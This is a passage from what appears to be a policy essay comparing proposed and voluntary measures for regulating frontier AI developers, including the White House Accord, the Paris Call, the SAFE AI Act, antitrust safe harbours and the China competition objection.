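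On 3 December the administration's AI task force gave each company until 31 December to form its internal team and hire its auditor. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that missing the date carries no penalty. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor can discover that a company has ignored its own controls, but because the company hires the auditor, an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model suggests that it would do little to slow the race.

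The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is looser still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

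| Measure | Who is bound | To what | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law on military uses (not passed) | The Pentagon, whichever supplier it uses | The same limits for every model | Courts and Congress | Depends on the law |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nobody | Nothing; it is a request | None | None |
| Amodei's plan, November (not law) | All frontier developers under US law | Risk assessments, testing and a 60–90 day wait | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | Government can block a model |
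| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers under US law | Federal safety standards and possible limits on speed | Government evaluators inside companies | Blocked release; liability for harm to third parties |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Four layers of controls and audits | Auditors whom the companies hire | None |
| Paris Call, November | Ten companies and six countries, voluntarily | Some outside testing and shared alerts | None known | None known |

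### Antitrust law and regulatory capture

Developers might prefer to agree on limits among themselves instead of waiting for Congress. Antitrust law makes this risky, because it restricts agreements between competitors to reduce output, divide markets or exchange sensitive commercial information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter even cooperation that is useful and legal.

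The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and developers can defend such tests as joint research. Felstead's list of possible collaborations also includes an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold, which is much harder to defend because it reduces what the companies produce. A joint refusal to sell the Pentagon models for certain uses might be harder still, since suppliers would be acting together against a customer.

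Felstead proposed that Congress create safe harbours for specified kinds of safety cooperation and that regulators publish guidance. Anthropic had asked for such guidance in 2024. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September, when he wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A statute largely avoids the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another.

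Critics also object to legislation for a different reason, regulatory capture. David Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November plan, and a Daily Wire opinion piece argued that Anthropic uses the threat from China to justify rules that would "entrench its own position". The economic reasoning is sound. If testing and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.3% of one quarter's revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would pay half of its annual revenue.

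Congress could exempt companies that do not train frontier models, which would protect most start-ups but not one trying to reach the frontier. Some of Amodei's requests also don't fit the charge well. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes weakening developers' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. A company seeking protection would usually want weaker liability and limits on state laws. The charge fits OpenAI's June proposal better. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal described the preemption of other laws in far more detail than the tests and assessors that were supposed to replace them.

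### Outsiders and verification

The White House Accord omits all foreign developers and Reflection, which supplies the Pentagon. A federal law could bind all developers in the United States and set conditions for foreign companies that sell there, but it could not recall open weights that people had already downloaded. That limit matters less for rules on use, because a statute that binds the Pentagon applies even when the Pentagon runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

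Enforcing a speed limit requires evidence from inside the company, because nobody outside can tell whether engineers are using a new model to design its successor on day 10 of a 14-day wait. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's logs might be able to tell. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that developers spend on AI research, which would avoid the difficult judgment of whether a particular model is safe enough. Either method needs qualified people, who are already scarce. METR, for example, lacked the capacity to test GPT-5.5 directly.

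Limits on military use are harder to check because the evidence is classified. Inspectors would need security clearances and the right to examine analysts' queries. A developer's own filters could also help. Without such checks, the Pentagon's lawyers would in practice decide how far the statute applied, much as they now decide what an any-lawful-use clause allows.

### Would limits on American developers favour China?

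The most serious objection to these rules is that Congress can bind American developers but not Chinese ones, so substitution would happen between countries instead of companies. Suppose the first country to automate AI research gains a lasting military and economic advantage, and American developers lead by only some months. A rule that delayed them by those months would let developers who answer to the Chinese Communist Party build dangerous AI first, without American evaluators to test it. In a war, soldiers who have to wait for a person's approval may lose to weapons that can act without it. Even if Congress later repealed the rule, American developers might not regain their lead.

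Restrained developers accept much of this reasoning. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage in computing power allows them to. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

The objection is stronger the longer the delay is relative to the lead. If the United States were six months ahead and a waiting period delayed it by two months, it would still be four months ahead. A halt of several years would erase any plausible lead. Lifland therefore concludes that a slowdown long enough to make AI safe probably requires an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

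The United States can also try to lengthen its lead. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. Chinese developers also train models on the outputs of American models. To the extent that they depend on this, slower American progress would slow them too, although it would also give them time to catch up.

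The AI Now Institute replies that companies have invoked an arms race with China since the mid-2010s to resist many kinds of regulation, including a federal data protection law. The objection could still be correct even if it serves the companies' interests. But accepting it too readily can block protections such as a data protection law, which might have restricted the broker's file of phone locations.

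Limits on surveillance are the easiest to defend, because China gains almost nothing if the Pentagon stops tracking Americans without a warrant. A ban on autonomous weapons is more open to the objection that it would give China an advantage, especially as models become more reliable. Congress could reduce that risk by exempting defences against incoming missiles, as the Pentagon's directive already does, and by reviewing the ban every few years.

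An agreement with China would need verification between governments that do not trust each other. The Toda Peace Institute proposes drawing on decades of arms control, and argues that a coalition of democracies cannot manage risks of this size alone. Amodei's essay mentions a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is a useful start, but reporting incidents would not by itself stop a country from racing.

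### How much would each measure help a developer that refuses?

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it refused two uses of its models, so a law against those uses would have helped it most. The chance of a rival supplying a model for them would fall to nearly zero, because the Pentagon could not lawfully use it. But the law would protect Anthropic only where it matched the company's own limits. If Congress banned autonomous weapons only inside the United States, Anthropic could still lose business by refusing to let its models be used in such weapons abroad. Its position might get worse, because officials could argue that Congress had considered the question and chosen to allow the weapons abroad.

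Rules on speed would not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but they would help a developer that wants to test a model for longer, because its rivals could not use that time to overtake it. SAFE's limits on capability growth would protect such a developer most, and the waiting period somewhat less. The White House Accord makes six competitors pay for similar audits, but a company that delays a release after a bad audit would still fall behind. The Paris Call could slightly increase the penalty for restraint, since OpenAI and Anthropic accepted duties that Google and Meta did not. An antitrust safe harbour would let willing developers slow down together, but any rival could decline to join.

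None of these measures would stop a customer from punishing a supplier for refusing something that remains legal. Congress could address that separately by amending the two supply chain statutes so that a developer that openly refuses a contract term loses only the sale and is not treated as a security risk for refusing.
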